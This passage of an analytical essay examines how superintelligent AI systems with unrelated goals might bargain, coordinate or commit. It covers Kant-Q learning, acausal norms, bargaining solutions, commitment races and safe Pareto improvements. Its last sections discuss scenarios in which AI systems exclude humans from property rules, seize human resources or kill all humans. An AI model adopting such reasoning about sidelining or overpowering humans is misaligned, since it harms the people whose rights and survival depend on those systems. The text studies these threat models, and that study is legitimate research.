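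A Kant-Q agent's table instead records the value of everyone taking the same action. After each step, the agent sees its own reward and a signal indicating whether all the agents acted alike. It updates the table only if they did, so the table never records a reward for exploiting someone. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that, if the agents try every action in every situation often enough, all their tables converge to the same values. Acting on those values gives a Kantian equilibrium. The proof covers symmetric games, in which an agent's reward does not depend on which player it is.

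The first test of the Kant-Q algorithm was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After 300,000 steps, the Kant-Q agents in all five runs had learned to always cooperate, while ordinary Q-learners had learned to always defect. Q-learners that received the average of both players' rewards also learned to cooperate.

The other test was a fishery that researchers first used to study language models. The models sustained it better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike. Each month, every agent asks for between 0 and 50 tons of fish. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 20 tons per agent. The best common policy is for each agent to take 10 tons from a full lake, because the other 10 tons per agent grow back to 20. This yields 120 tons per agent over twelve months.

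| Method | Number of agents | Months fished | Tons per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, exploring together | 5 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, exploring separately | 5 | 5.4 | 50 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Kant-Q, exploring together | 200 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, exploring separately | 200 | 1 | 20 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 200 | 1 | 20 |

Kant-Q learned the best policy only when the agents explored together. They agreed on a random seed beforehand, so during training they all tried the same randomly chosen catch at every step. Agents that explored separately rarely acted alike, so they rarely learned anything. If none of five agents favoured a particular catch, the chance that all five would try it on the same step was about one in a million.

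These results show that agents can be taught to reason this way, and that doing so can keep a resource from collapsing without a central planner. They are not evidence that independent agents would come to reason this way on their own, because the developers gave every agent the same algorithm and, in the successful fishery runs, the same random seed. Bharadwaj and colleagues recommend the method mainly for copies of one AI system. They also warn that a Kant-Q agent neither detects nor punishes an agent that always defects.

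### When "the same" is unclear

Kant-Q depends on every agent having the same available actions and valuing a common action equally. The pi system and the paperclip system do not meet this condition. *Designed to Cooperate* (Loke, 2021) proposes that robots from different owners ask which action they would want all of them to take, but notes that robots with different payoffs may give different answers. For example, the pi system might want everyone to use electricity for processors, while the paperclip system might want everyone to use it for furnaces.

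Even agents in identical positions can have trouble coordinating. Istrate discusses a game, described by Hofstadter, in which twenty people may each send in their name, and a person who does so wins a prize only if nobody else does. Nobody wins if everyone sends a name or if no one does. The best shared strategy is for each player to send their name with probability 1/20, which gives each a 1.9% chance of winning. If they could pick one winner by lottery, each would have a 5% chance.

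Several common actions can also be equally good, and agents that choose different ones may do badly. In one of Istrate's games, each player gets 5 if they both choose the first option or both choose the third. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they get only 1 and 2. Finding the best common strategy can also be hard when agents may randomise. Istrate proves that the general problem is NP-hard even for two players in identical positions, so probably no method solves all large cases quickly.

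Multiplying everyone's actions by a common factor lets agents act differently, but it can preserve an unequal starting point. Suppose heavy use makes the power station less efficient, so a system that draws x when the total draw is X gets x(1 − X). However the total is divided, each system would want to scale both draws until X is one half. Draws of 0.45 and 0.05 are therefore a Kantian equilibrium, although the paperclip system, which draws 0.05, gets only 0.025. If both followed self-interest, each would draw 1/3 and get about 0.111. Kordonis objects to Roemer's theory on similar grounds, arguing that a player at a great disadvantage has little reason to cooperate if it could do better by acting alone.

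The outcome of this reasoning also depends on how the agents describe their actions. *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) gives the example of two countries that both benefit from lower emissions, though the first can reduce them more cheaply. Each country could ask what would happen if both changed their emission cuts by the same factor, or if both changed their spending by the same factor. The physical choices are the same under either description, but the two questions lead to different outcomes.

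| What the countries scale together | First country's payoff | Second country's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each follows self-interest) | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Emission cuts | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| Spending | 2.03 | 2.03 |

Both countries do better under either version than by following self-interest. But the first country does best if "doing the same" means making the same emission cuts, and the second if it means spending the same amount. They could therefore both sincerely apply the Kantian test and still propose different rules. Sloev and Lianos show that the difference can disappear when the players are identical, so the problem may be easy to miss in simple examples.

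In an earlier exchange with Roemer, Itai Sher argued that the theory needs a morally privileged way to measure actions. Roemer agreed that the measure matters, but replied that finding the relevant symmetry is part of moral reasoning. If Roemer is right, the two systems would need to agree about fairness before the test could give them a shared rule. They might also choose strategically how to describe their actions. *Moral Geometry* (2026) studies a Kantian player that picks the scale of measurement before it meets a self-interested player.

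### Cooperation between agents that never meet

Some writers extend the evidential argument to agents that can't communicate or affect one another. In 2017, Oesterheld proposed an idea now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many distant agents that reason in similar ways but have different goals. An agent that decides to advance the others' goals thereby gets evidence that they will advance its own.

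Suppose the pi system owns a moon whose metal is poor for processors but excellent for paperclips. Using the metal for processors is worth 1 to the pi system, and turning it into paperclips is worth 4 to a paperclip system. Far away, there are equal numbers of paperclip systems and other pi systems, and each paperclip system has a moon whose metal is poor for paperclips but excellent for processors. If every system used its moon for the other kind's goal, both kinds would better achieve their own goals.

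Let r be the increase in the probability that a distant paperclip system helps, given that this pi system does. The decision is also evidence about the other pi systems, which would give up digits by helping, so let q be the corresponding increase for them. If the pi system cares about digits everywhere, and there are so many other systems that its own moon hardly matters, helping is good news when 4r is greater than q. If r is 0.1 and q is 0.5, helping is bad news, because the other pi systems would give up more digits than the paperclip systems would provide.

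Small correlations can therefore matter in a large world, but the world's size doesn't make the correlation between unlike minds strong enough. Two systems with different designs and goals may reason differently about whether to help. They would also have to estimate which goals are common in places they can't observe. Anyone who accepts the causal objection to cooperating with a rival at the power station will also reject this argument.

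If the argument works, it could restrain even an agent with no local rivals. A pi system that could seize the whole station might reason that paperclip systems elsewhere hold the same advantage over pi systems. Its own restraint would then be evidence that those paperclip systems also show restraint. But the pi system might discount this evidence if it cared only about digits on Earth.

### Acausal normalcy

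Critch thinks distant civilisations would do better to work out norms that nearly all of them could accept than to look for trades with particular partners. He calls the result "acausal normalcy", where "acausal" means without causal contact. Each civilisation would ask which norms others would endorse if they were asking the same question. Critch compares this apparently circular reasoning to self-supporting proofs like those that let two programs cooperate. He adds that it takes much less computation than simulating other civilisations in detail.

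Critch's main candidates are norms about boundaries, meaning approximate separations between parts of the world, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. For civilisations, this would mean that aliens should obtain humanity's consent in some form before visiting Earth. Critch expects these norms to be widely acceptable because boundaries are fundamental to how living and moral beings exist, and because different observers can recognise many of the same ones.

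The norm resembles universal freedom, and it gives distant agents a possible way to arrive at a similar standard independently. But software and unclaimed resources still have no obvious boundaries. Distant civilisations might also prefer to merge their goals into one instead of protecting separate spheres. Critch replies that they would first have to settle whether, how and how far to merge, which is a question about boundaries. That may be true, but norms for negotiating a merger need not protect separate spheres afterwards.

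Critch does not expect these norms to make AI safe. He strongly suspects that they are "not so compelling that AI technologies would automatically discover and obey them". Humans already know many norms about boundaries and often break them. He also denies that acausal normalcy solves the problem of human extinction.

### The cosmic host

In a 2024 paper, Bostrom considers a similar possibility at the scale of the cosmos. He uses "cosmic host" to mean any entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail across the cosmos. The host might consist of advanced civilisations elsewhere in a large universe, the operators of a simulation that contains us, or the supernatural beings of religious traditions. Bostrom argues that if its members have norms, humans and the AI systems they build may have moral or prudential reasons to follow them, and that a superintelligence may be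 better than humans at discovering those norms.

The early 2026 reply to Bostrom breaks this proposal into a series of assumptions, each dependent on the ones before it. Advanced civilisations must be rational in a sense that makes them comparable, and at least some must be able to coordinate. They must have stable preferences about what happens on a cosmic scale. Some of those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them.

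The reply gives reasons to doubt several of these. Intelligence might take such different forms that civilisations can't predict one another well, which would weaken any correlation between their choices. Some civilisations might stay hidden, or take no interest in what happens beyond their own territory. If one civilisation were strong enough to impose its wishes with negligible effort, others might obey it, but under the reply's account that would be domination rather than a norm.

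A superintelligence might also be unable to establish by reasoning alone that a cosmic host exists. The reply suggests that it could need evidence from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Even if the pi system concluded that distant civilisations probably exist, it would still have to work out what they want and whether that is relevant to how it divides a power station on Earth.

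## When several fair rules conflict

Suppose one of the routes described so far succeeds, and the pi system and the paperclip system both sincerely want to follow a fair rule. They can still end up with nothing if each follows a different fair rule.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a game with this structure. The same structure could arise at the power station if it can run at high or low voltage and each system has to set its own equipment without seeing the other's setting. If the settings differ, the station shuts down.

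| | Paperclip system sets high | Paperclip system sets low |
|---|---|---|
| **Pi system sets high** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pi system sets low** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither system can gain by breaking an agreement, as it could in the prisoner's dilemma, because a mismatch leaves both with 0. But they rank the two agreements differently. High voltage gives the larger total, 5 instead of 4, and low voltage gives equal payoffs. They could also choose between the voltages by tossing a coin that both can see, which would give them 3 and 1.5 on average. The product of those averages is 4.5, compared with 4 for either voltage alone. A system could defend any of these three choices as fair. One that cares about the total will set its equipment to high, one that cares about equality will set it to low, and one that maximises the product will look for a coin to toss.

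Stastny and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement, meaning conflict between agents that follow different fair rules. Universal freedom does not settle it, because either voltage lets both systems pursue their goals, and "the same freedom" could mean equal payoffs, the same fraction of each system's best possible payoff, or an equal chance for each to get its way.

Some agreements are hard to defend as fair. Stastny and colleagues call a rule impartial if swapping the players' labels makes no difference to it. If one agreement gave the players 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, no reasonable impartial rule would rank the second higher, because it has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worse-off player with less. In a symmetrical game, where one agreement gives the players 3 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 3, a fair coin toss satisfies every impartial rule.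 The difficult cases are asymmetrical games with several defensible agreements, and two systems with unrelated goals will probably face many of them.

### Four solutions and their axioms

A bargaining solution is a method for choosing one of the possible agreements. It usually measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, which is 0 for both systems here. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, and Stastny and colleagues discuss the main candidates.

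| Solution | What it chooses | Choice in the voltage game | Axioms it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of the gains | Coin toss (3, 1.5) | Monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The Pareto-optimal agreement that gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain | Coin toss (3, 1.5) | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Egalitarian | The largest gain for whoever gains least | Low voltage (2, 2) | Invariance to rescaling |
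| Utilitarian | The largest total | High voltage (4, 1) | Invariance to rescaling, monotonicity |

All four rules are impartial and choose Pareto-optimal agreements. Baumann notes that people don't usually count the utilitarian rule as a bargaining solution, because it can leave a party worse off than no agreement would. The other axioms in the table also sound reasonable, but each rule violates at least one of them.

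**Invariance to rescaling** means the choice should not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility. Multiplying all of the paperclip system's payoffs by ten leaves its preferences unchanged. High voltage then yields 4 and 10, and low voltage yields 2 and 20. The utilitarian solution switches to low voltage, because the total gain is 22 instead of 14, and the egalitarian solution switches to high voltage, because the smaller gain is 4 instead of 2. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still select the coin toss.

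**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** means that removing options nobody chose should not change the choice. Suppose the systems can divide 100 units of current between them, and each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give them 50 each. Now suppose the paperclip system's furnaces can use at most 50 units. The even split is still possible, and it remains the Nash solution. But the paperclip system's largest possible gain has fallen to 50, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives it about 33 units and the pi system about 67.

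**Monotonicity** means, roughly, that a party should not lose when its own options improve. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky showed in 1975 that the Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the systems can get 75 each, or either system can get 100 while the other gets nothing, and they can also use lotteries over these outcomes. The Nash solution gives them 75 each. Then a new transformer lets the pi system get 100 while the paperclip system gets 70. Whatever the pi system gets, the paperclip system can now do at least as well as before. But 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so the Nash solution cuts the paperclip system's payoff to 70. The utilitarian solution also cuts it to 70, because a total of 170 is more than 150. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each system about 77.

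### What intelligence leaves open

John Nash proved that his bargaining solution is the only one that is impartial, Pareto-optimal, invariant to rescaling and independent of irrelevant alternatives. Any superintelligence could check the proof, but the proof takes these axioms as premises. An agent that gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives to keep monotonicity makes no mistake in logic or prediction. Superintelligent agents therefore have no shared answer to converge on unless there is a moral truth about which axioms matter most and they can discover it.

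Each system also has a stake in which solution they choose. The pi system gets 4 under the utilitarian solution and 2 under the egalitarian one, so if it wants as many digits as possible, it has reason to find the case for utilitarianism persuasive.

Intelligence might still narrow the choice. No fact determines how many decimals of pi are worth one paperclip, so two systems with unrelated goals might both reject solutions that depend on an exchange rate between their goals. That would leave the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which agree in the voltage game but differ by 17 units of current in the limited-furnace case.

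Baumann also mentions a model that supports the Nash solution without starting from axioms. Two parties take turns making offers, and as they become more patient, their agreement approaches the Nash solution. This is a better reason to expect convergence than the axioms are, because each party only pursues its own interest. But the result depends on the parties taking turns and being equally patient. A more patient party can hold out for more, and a system that could make a single final offer would get nearly everything.

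Two systems that accepted the Nash solution could still disagree about how to apply it, because they might have different beliefs about what each would get without an agreement. Stastny and colleagues count disagreement about which beliefs are reasonable as another possible source of normative disagreement.

### Agents that meet after training

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents that separately learned to cooperate have to deal with each other. They used four games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the coin game described earlier, where the meaning of cooperation is fairly clear. The other two were a repeated version of the voltage game and a new coin game. In the new coin game, both players have to step onto a shared coin together to collect it, and one player benefits more. A player can also collect certain coins of its own colour alone. Always collecting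 the shared coins gives the largest total payoff, but a rule that penalises inequality lets the less favoured player take one of its own coins now and then.

The agents used two learning algorithms. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, an agent accounts for how changing its own strategy will affect what its opponent learns next. LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness. The other algorithm, a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, uses a welfare function, which is a formula that scores how good an outcome is for the players together. The agent learns to cooperate in the way that maximises this score, and it punishes an opponent that departs from that plan. The researchers used the total payoff as one welfare function and the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality as another.

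They then compared pairs that had trained together with pairs whose members had trained apart. A pair scored 1 if it reached the best outcome under any of the welfare functions in use and 0 if cooperation failed, so the score did not favour one idea of fairness.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original coin game, agents that had trained separately usually still cooperated. In the two bargaining games, their performance dropped slightly if they followed the same welfare function and sharply if they followed different ones. LOLA agents had trouble in the repeated voltage game even though nobody had given them a standard of fairness. Some pairs learned to use one agreement and some the other, so agents from different pairs could try to use different agreements.

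When tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game disagreed about welfare, their score depended on which player held which welfare function. Two agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that both disliked inequality scored 0.95. When one player maximised the total and the other disliked inequality, they scored only 0.12, but when they swapped welfare functions, they scored 0.92. In the low-scoring pairing, each player probably insisted on the rule that favoured it, while in the high-scoring one each was content with less. Self-interested systems that choose their own standards would tend to end up in the low-scoring pairing.

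These 2021 experiments used small neural networks and lookup tables. The agents knew each other's rewards but could not discuss their differences. The researchers also discarded some runs in which agents trained to maximise the total had learned the equal outcome instead. In the new coin game, nearly all the LOLA agents leaned towards equality, so pairs that the researchers sorted into different groups failed little more than pairs from the same group. The experiments show that agents can each learn to cooperate and still fail with a stranger. They can't show how often superintelligences would fail, because superintelligences could at least notice the problem and talk about it.

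### The price of flexibility

The researchers also built agents that accepted more than one welfare function. Each agent starts with one function and watches its opponent. If the opponent is following a different function that the agent also accepts, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes its opponent only for behavior that none of the agent's accepted functions explains.

This helped a great deal. In the repeated voltage game, coordination failed only when the agents' lists had nothing in common. In the new coin game, the pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when one agent became flexible and 0.91 when the other did.

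But a flexible agent can lose out to an inflexible one. If the pi system accepts either voltage and the paperclip system accepts only the low one, they will end up with the low one. The paperclip system gets its favourite agreement because it was less reasonable. If both systems expect this, both have reason to accept fewer options, and then there may be no option they both accept.

Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose the pi system follows a policy that belongs to a high-voltage equilibrium, and the paperclip system follows one that belongs to a low-voltage equilibrium. In the low-voltage equilibrium, the pi system gets 2 and can't gain by changing its policy, so no policy gets it more than 2 against this paperclip system. By the same reasoning, the paperclip system can't get more than 1 against this pi system. So the two systems get at most 2 and 1,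 which is no better for either than the agreement it likes less. A policy that does better than this against agents with other rules must let some agent exploit it.

### Racing to commit

An agent that benefits from being inflexible has reason to make itself inflexible before its rival does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents that commit too early for this reason can cause disaster.

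Suppose each system can either commit to its preferred voltage or wait. If only one commits, the other does best to match it. If both wait, they toss the coin.

| | Paperclip system waits | Paperclip system binds itself to low |
|---|---|---|
| **Pi system waits** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Pi system binds itself to high** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each system does better by binding itself if the other waits, and by waiting if the other binds itself. If neither can tell what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each binds itself with probability 1/3. Both then bind themselves one time in nine, which shuts the station down. The systems average about 2.67 and 1.33, less than the 3 and 1.5 they would get if neither could bind itself. Readable commitments could get two systems out of a prisoner's dilemma, but here they make both systems worse off.

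Greater intelligence may not help, because thinking takes time. A system that waits until it fully understands its rival may have to give way because the rival has already committed to a demand. It might do better to commit before it learns what the rival has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one, but a rival that knew about this promise could exploit it by demanding more.

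Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's earlier bad behaviour led to their present options. Such an agent gives in to a commitment once it exists, so its rival gains by making one. Superintelligences might avoid the race by refusing on principle to reward commitments made to exploit them, but they would need to agree on what counts as exploitation. The paperclip system might regard a commitment to high voltage as a grab for four fifths of the benefits, while the pi system might regard it as support for the most productive arrangement.

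### Focal points and rules about rules

If one agreement stands out to both systems, they may not need to agree on why it is fair. In a symmetrical game, treating both players alike is an obvious choice. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) accept that some games have a single focal equilibrium but maintain that in many games it isn't clear which equilibrium to play. In the voltage game, payoffs of 2 and 2 stand out because they are equal, but they stop being equal if one system measures its utility in different units. The coin toss is a stronger candidate because two well-known solutions choose it, but that would persuade only systems that already ranked those solutions above the utilitarian and egalitarian ones.

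Agents could also adopt a rule for settling disagreements about rules, which Stastny and colleagues call a higher-order norm. For example, two systems that favour different welfare functions could toss a coin, adopt the function that most other agents use, or adopt the one that satisfies the most axioms. These methods can give different answers, so the systems might also disagree about which higher-order norm to use.

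This regress may still be useful if the differences get smaller at each step. Suppose one system proposes an even chance of either voltage and the other proposes a 60% chance of high. The pi system's expected payoff is 3 under the first proposal and 3.2 under the second, and the paperclip system's is 1.5 under the first and 1.4 under the second. Either system would lose little by giving way. But if neither does and the station shuts down, they lose as much as they would have in the original dispute.

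Yudkowsky has suggested that an agent facing one with a different idea of fairness should sometimes accept an offer it considers unfair, but rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by insisting on it. If the paperclip system considers low voltage fair and the pi system insists on high, the paperclip system could accept high voltage with probability 0.49. The pi system then expects 1.96, slightly less than the 2 it would get by accepting low voltage. The paperclip system expects 0.49 instead of the 0 it would get by always refusing. This policy removes the reward for stubbornness without requiring a shared idea of fairness. But the station still shuts down about half the time if the pi system sincerely believes that high voltage is fair and won't give way.

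### Making failure cheaper

Two systems that can't agree on a fair rule may still agree on how to make that failure less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a change to how agents play a game as a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have played.

In their example, two countries both claim a desert that contains oil. Each lets a trusted representative decide whether to demand the desert or give it up, and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better for a country whatever the other does, so by default both representatives raise one. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

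The countries could instead instruct their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as being as bad as war, perhaps by tying the representatives' pay to whether demands clash. The table shows the resulting payoffs.

| What the representatives do | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs without armies | Payoffs the representatives act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
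| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same demands. But if the representatives clash, each country now gets 1 instead of losing 3. The countries don't need to know how likely a clash is or agree on who should get the desert. Each country's instructions apply only if the other country gives matching ones, since otherwise one country could profit by sending an army.

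Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is plausible only if the representatives care about the payoffs in their instructions. A representative that knew a clash was harmless and cared about its country's actual payoff would have less reason to back down.

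The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two similar methods for AI systems. One is to bargain as usual but settle any breakdown by simulating a war and honouring the result. At the power station, where the pi system would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, a breakdown would then leave the pi system with an expected 60 instead of 50, and the paperclip system with 40 instead of 30. The other method is to give a system a surrogate goal. The paperclip system could build a successor that also dislikes something harmless, such as the display of a particular meaningless number, and gives in to threats to display it as readily as to threats against its furnaces. If the harmless threat is slightly more effective or takes fewer resources to carry out, a rival will prefer it. If the successor refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the successor loses no furnaces.

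None of these methods produces a shared standard of fairness. If they work, agents can avoid the worst results of war while still disagreeing about what each deserves, so there is more reason to expect peace than agreement on a rule such as universal freedom.

### Choosing an improvement

The systems must still agree on which improvement to adopt, and they may rank the possibilities differently. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, offer a partial solution for programs that can read one another's code. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, each lists the fallback outcomes it would accept, and the programs play an outcome that appears on both lists. A program can vary its list by opponent, so it can offer a fallback to one without offering it to all.

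The fallbacks a program should list depend on the least that each system gets in any Pareto-optimal agreement. In the voltage game, this is 2 for the pi system and 1 for the paperclip system. The pi system can safely list fallbacks that give the paperclip system 1, because the paperclip system could have got that much by giving in completely and so gains nothing by being stubborn. The paperclip system can likewise list fallbacks that give the pi system 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player does at least as well by listing such fallbacks. A clash then leaves the pi system with at least 2 and the paperclip system with at least 1, instead of 0 each. A lottery with equal chances of high voltage, low voltage and a shutdown would produce exactly these averages.

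The guarantee is modest because both systems would do at least as well under either voltage. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, in games of this kind, players can fail to improve on this minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study what agents can achieve if they can also pay one another. The agents first play a symbolic version of the game, for instance by writing down "high" or "low", and their answers determine what they actually do and pay. In the voltage game, this method can produce the following payoffs.

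| What the systems write | Original payoffs | Payoffs with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "high" | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both write "low" | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Different answers | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

If both write "low", for example, they run the station at high voltage and the pi system pays 1 to the paperclip system. The pi system's new payoffs are always half its old ones plus 2, so its incentives have the same structure as before. But only the pi system benefits, because the total is already at its maximum when both write "high", and so the method can't raise the paperclip system's payoffs without changing its incentives. The paperclip system loses nothing by agreeing, but it might reasonably ask for something in return, and then the two systems would be bargaining again.

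Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player. Payments made safe improvements available much more often and increased their average benefit. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, because they can shift gains from one player to the other.

### When agents would agree to it

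Agents may reject a change that would leave them all better off if each fears that accepting it will weaken its own position. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's programs exactly, choose their own programs independently, and are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to relax these assumptions. It reports that the main argument does not seem to require simultaneous commitments, but it has not yet checked this precisely. It also notes that one version of the procedure offers the fallback too freely, so an opponent risks little by making aggressive demands.

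Making conflict less destructive can also encourage bolder demands, much as insurance can encourage carelessness. If the pi system expects a simulated war instead of a real one, it might demand 80% of the current instead of 60%. The paperclip system would then have reason to insist on the threat of a real war. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks agents may accept an improvement only if they can verify that their participation won't lead the other side to demand more. This is hard to verify because it depends on what the other system would have done in a situation that never occurred.

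The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. Systems or their developers might accidentally rule out these improvements before anyone understands them well enough. For instance, developers might, for good safety reasons, forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to make later conflicts less destructive.

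## Unequal power and who the rule protects

An old objection to basing morality on mutual advantage is that it protects only those who can help or harm the others. The people who used to get their electricity from the power station may be unable to help or harm the two systems.

### Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal in strength, because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Everyone therefore has something to fear and a reason to accept a common authority. Hobbes also wrote that a man with irresistible power would have no reason not to rule the rest as he saw fit. A superintelligence that no human conspiracy could threaten would be in that position.

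David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would be under no restraint of justice toward them and they could own no property. He saw our relation to animals in this way. He added that Europeans' great superiority in power had tempted them to see American Indians in the same way and throw off all restraints of justice toward them.

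Among superintelligences, humans could be in the position of Hume's weak creatures. The gentle treatment he describes depends on sympathy, and the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect sympathy from a system whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. Even a kind superintelligence would leave people dependent on its kindness, so they would lack freedom as non-domination.

Gauthier openly accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He did require that nobody enter a bargain with gains made by worsening another party's position, but an agent has reason to accept that limit only towards those it expects to cooperate with. Many philosophers see the exclusion as a reason to reject the theory as an account of morality, but this objection does not help predict what superintelligences will do. If Gauthier is right about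 how self-interested agents behave, superintelligences could exclude humans, however wrong that would be.

In Fearon's bargaining model, the weaker side can insist on little. Suppose the station is worth 100, a superintelligence would win a war against humans with probability 0.99, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. The superintelligence expects 98 from a war, so it will accept no less in a settlement. The humans expect 0 from a war, so a peaceful settlement could leave them with between 0 and 2.

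They would do better if they could cause more damage while losing. The superintelligence would accept as little as 79 if sabotage raised its wartime losses from 1 to 20. In this model, a weak party gains more from being able to wreck the station than from a slightly better chance of winning it.

### One dominant system or several

A system stronger than everyone else combined doesn't need a rule. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would generally have reason to respect human property, but he makes an exception for an agent that could kill all humans by itself and quickly build everything it needed. Such an agent would have no instrumental reason not to take everything, because there would be no other agents whose trust it could lose.

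Assadi considers this unlikely. He relies on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve AI software could set off an explosion in capability, and if it is below 1, the improvement dies out. Assadi thinks r has recently been about equally likely to be above or below 1. But AI has improved while computing power and data were also growing, and a sudden explosion would leave no time to add much of either. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%, a personal judgement based on estimates he calls extremely noisy.

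Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are less confident that there will be several rivals. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their 2025 book, they say this is hard to predict. One system might use a breakthrough to dominate its competitors, or several might merge or build a joint successor. They count any amount of machinery as a single AI if it does not seriously compete with itself. By this standard, a million copies of the pi system are one agent if they all work towards the same end. A large number of AI systems therefore might not create a balance of power.

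Several comparable systems with different goals may well want a rule, but they have to decide whom it covers. Suppose humans own 10 of the station's 100 units of current and the two systems own 45 each. If the systems exclude the humans, they can have 50 each. Both prefer that unless they would lose something by excluding the humans. Hadfield and Weingast's model of joint punishment suggests that a rule can survive without protecting those whose help makes no difference to its enforcement.

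### Property as a shared interest

Assadi thinks that AI systems that owned property would lose a great deal by excluding humans. He proposes that AI systems with lasting goals should have the right to earn wages, own things and make contracts. A paperclip maximiser could then work, invest and buy paperclips. If it joined other systems in seizing human property, any of them could have its own property seized next. Even a system that nobody robbed would find less to buy, because others would work and invest less once their property was insecure.

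Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has private and state wealth of about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and could easily defeat them in a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that it would destroy trust in property everywhere. He also cites War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned grain and suppressed private trade between 1918 and 1921. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

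This evidence is weaker than it looks because Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from the people who ran its farms and factories. Humans who lived off rents in an economy run by AI would be more like absentee landlords. After the Second World War, the Japanese government forced such landlords to sell their land at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless. The economy then grew rapidly, so investors evidently did not conclude that the government would seize factories next.

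The strength of the deterrent depends on how much the systems could gain and how much they risk losing. In the example above, taking the humans' current raises each system's holding from 45 to 50. If this also creates a probability x that a system later loses everything, its expected holding is 50(1 − x), which is less than 45 only if x is above 10%. If humans owned half the current, each system could double its holding from 25 to 50, and x would have to be above 50%. If humans owned only 1 unit, x would only have to be above 1%. Humans would therefore be safest when they owned little. Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property, which helps his argument.

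Yudkowsky and Soares think x would be close to zero. Two AI systems could agree to respect each other's things without pretending that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Humans, similarly, did not respect the property of dodos. They point out that if you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief who might rob you.

They add that AI systems able to inspect each other's minds would not need to judge one another's honesty by how they treated humans. Humans could not take part in such arrangements because they could neither propose a trustworthy design for a joint AI nor recognise a design that would cheat them.

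Assadi doubts that inspection would work this well. Neural networks are opaque, and a jointly built enforcer could contain a hidden back door or be too complicated for the weaker party to check. He argues that as long as systems predict each other's behaviour from past conduct, they have reason to care how others treat humans. His argument is strongest for early AI systems, because a superintelligence would probably be better at understanding its rivals and so have less need to judge them by how they treat humans.

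### Who would be next

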